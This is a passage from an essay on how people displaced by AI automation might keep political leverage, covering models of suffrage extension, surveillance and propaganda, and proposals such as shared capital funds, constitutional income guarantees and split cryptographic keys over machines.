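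But Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that an elite might extend the vote even if the people without it pose no threat. Suppose 100 people can vote and the government has a budget of 100, which it could spend on sewers worth 1.5 to each person. A candidate who offers the money to 51 of the voters can give them nearly 2 each, so he beats a candidate who offers sewers. The average voter then gets 1 instead of 1.5. If 900 more people had the vote, a candidate would need 501 supporters and could give each of them only 0.2, so the candidate who offers sewers would win. Members of the elite who don't know whether they would be among the 51 do better by letting the others vote.

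Lizzeri and Persico argue that British public spending and party competition changed as their model implies, but they add that the reforms don't seem to have caused a large transfer of money from the elite to the new voters. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but a world war came in between. Both motives were probably at work, and which mattered more is still in dispute.

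If Lizzeri and Persico are correct, people's right to vote depends less on their ability to revolt, which is encouraging for those who may lose that ability. Landlords might defend everyone's right to vote to stop the government from handing out favours to the owners of AI companies. But they would do so only while they wanted the same things from the government as everyone else. Cholera gave rich Victorians a reason to care about the drains in poor districts. A landlord with private security and his own water supply would have less reason to prefer public services to favours for his neighbours, especially if displaced voters also wanted to tax his flats.

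### What surveillance does to opposition

A ruler can leave people discontented if he can stop them from acting together. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will protest alone, a second will protest if he sees one other, a third if he sees two, and so on. Once the first person starts, all 100 join. If the police arrest the second person the night before, only the first person protests. The other 98 are just as angry as before, but each is waiting for a larger crowd.

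Police who can't identify that second person have to arrest a lot of people or try to satisfy everyone. Digital surveillance can help them find him. The political scientist Xu Xu modelled this choice formally in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021). In the model, a dictator with better information spends more on arresting his most determined opponents and less on benefits for the whole population. Xu also compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. For displaced people, surveillance could therefore mean lower benefits as well as more arrests.

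*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The technology helps human police, who still have to make the arrests, so the study may understate how much a fully automated force could reduce unrest.

Rulers can also influence what people believe. Egorov and Sonin present a model in which citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one. They think there is a 30% chance that their ruler is strong, so without further news they would remove him. Suppose the state media always praise a strong ruler and praise a weak one 43% of the time. Citizens then hear praise 60% of the time, and when they do, there is an even chance that the ruler is strong, which is just enough for them to keep him. Partly honest propaganda therefore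 raises his chance of survival from zero to 60%. But if citizens think there is more than a 43% chance that he can fake the news whenever he likes, they ignore the praise and the propaganda fails. AI that made fakes effortless could therefore weaken a ruler's propaganda, but it would also make it harder for his opponents to trust one another's messages.

Surveillance doesn't always stop people from coordinating. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions, many of them holding blank sheets of paper, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. They were able to protest together because millions of people had the same grievance at the same time and didn't need an organiser to tell them about it. The police then used phone records and cameras to track down some of the protesters.

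### Can people lock in protection while they still have leverage?

If people are going to lose their leverage, they could use it now to secure lasting protections. This is hard because, as Grossman (2002) explains in *Constitution or Conflict?*, groups keep to a constitution only if each does better by obeying it than by fighting. A constitution therefore can't enforce itself when one side has a big advantage in a civil conflict. The owners of an obedient robot army would have such an advantage, so anyone proposing protections for displaced people needs to say who would enforce them once such an army exists.

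One approach is to give everyone a share of the automated capital. In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a national fund financed by an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and a 2.5% tax on privately held land. The fund would distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. People who owned shares wouldn't need anyone to hire them, and anyone who took those shares would have to break the same property laws that protect the rich.

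But people can lose shares without anyone breaking the law. In 1992, Russia began giving privatisation vouchers to nearly all of its roughly 150 million citizens. Many people short of money sold them cheaply or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and managers and a few financiers ended up owning much of the country's industry. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this, but people would then depend on whoever managed the fund.

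Land reform has a better record. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute both reforms to the fear of communism. Neither country was a democracy, yet both remained fairly equal for decades. The new owners could feed themselves from the land, and their governments still wanted their loyalty. Displaced people with land could also feed themselves, but their governments might not want their loyalty.

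Courts would have to enforce either kind of ownership, and somebody would have to make the owners of the machines obey the courts. Ownership would probably survive if the displaced lost their leverage gradually, because landlords and pension funds would defend the same laws, but it wouldn't survive a ruler who no longer needed any of these groups.

**Income rights.** A country could instead write a guaranteed income into its constitution. Alaska comes close. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built from oil money, but its constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the dividend. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the legislature has to approve the spending every year. The dividend was very popular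 with voters, but that didn't prevent the cut.

A constitutional guarantee would be harder to cut but would last only as long as the constitution. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at 16 years. If the risk of failure stayed constant, about 11% of them would last 50 years. The risk differs greatly between democracies and is presumably much lower in rich, long-established ones.

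In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue that the US Constitution has lasted partly because it keeps the stakes of politics low, for powerful groups as well as ordinary citizens. Its takings clause, for example, requires the government to pay for any property it takes. By this argument, a modest guaranteed income might last longer than a generous one, because the owners would gain less by overthrowing it. A modest income would be a problem for people with no other income, but less so in a very rich economy, where an income that seemed generous to its recipients could still cost the owners relatively little.

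**Shared control.** The third approach is to give people power over the machines themselves. *The benevolence of the butcher* suggests doing this with a divided cryptographic key. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any 60 of 100 holders can use it together, but no fewer can. Any 41 holders could then block an order by refusing. According to the post, a scheme for a whole country would have to stop a single person from freezing everything, while still giving real power to thousands or millions of people who acted together.

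Millions of people can't approve every order a machine receives, but each could hold part of a key used to approve general permissions. These permissions would expire unless enough people renewed them, so the machines would stop working for an owner who lost public consent. But the key holders would have a collective action problem. Suppose a woman would lose $1 million if the owners gained full control, and her part of the key has a one in a million chance of deciding whether they do. Keeping it is worth $1 to her, so she might reasonably sell it for $100. At that price, the owners could buy 60 million parts for $6 billion. A ban on sales would help only if the authorities could detect secret payments.

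The lock would do some of the enforcing, so people wouldn't have to rely on a court to restrain an army that already obeyed somebody else. This makes shared control the only one of these proposals that tries to prevent the imbalance in Grossman's model. But it fails if the owners can remove the lock or build another system without one. Somebody would have to inspect every large data centre, including those in other countries, a requirement the post also describes as a weakness. If people set up the inspections and the lock early enough, shared control could keep working after they lose their other leverage, but it is the proposal furthest from being ready to use.

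### Was a coalition forming in 2026?

Concern about AI crosses party lines in the United States. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In the 2026 campaigns, Byron Donalds, a Republican in Florida, and Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York, both supported state rules that much of the industry opposed.

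Polls show what people worry about, but votes are better evidence of what they would give up to prevent it. In November 2026, voters in three states supported higher taxes on high incomes, but Californians rejected a proposed tax on billionaires.

Proposition 42, California's ban on new state taxes on financial assets, gives the owners of those assets the sort of lasting protection that displaced people would want. Any Californian plan to pay displaced people from a tax on shares in AI companies would now have to win a statewide vote.

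Legislation and agreements on AI, including the White House accord, have mostly dealt with safety rather than who owns the machines. People who worry about unsafe AI could ally with people who worry about losing their income, because both want limits on what AI companies can do. So far the two groups haven't had to agree on how to divide the money.

A coalition of displaced people can hardly form while so few people are displaced. With unemployment at 4%, a nurse or an electrician has little reason to campaign for a share of automated capital, and the young workers whom AI may already be affecting are a small group with little money. Mass displacement would give far more people a reason to organise, but by then strikes would no longer threaten employers. People would have the best chance of agreeing on protection when many had lost their jobs but employers still needed the rest. Nobody knows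 how long that period would last, and if machines replaced most workers within a few years, people might have only one or two elections in which to act.
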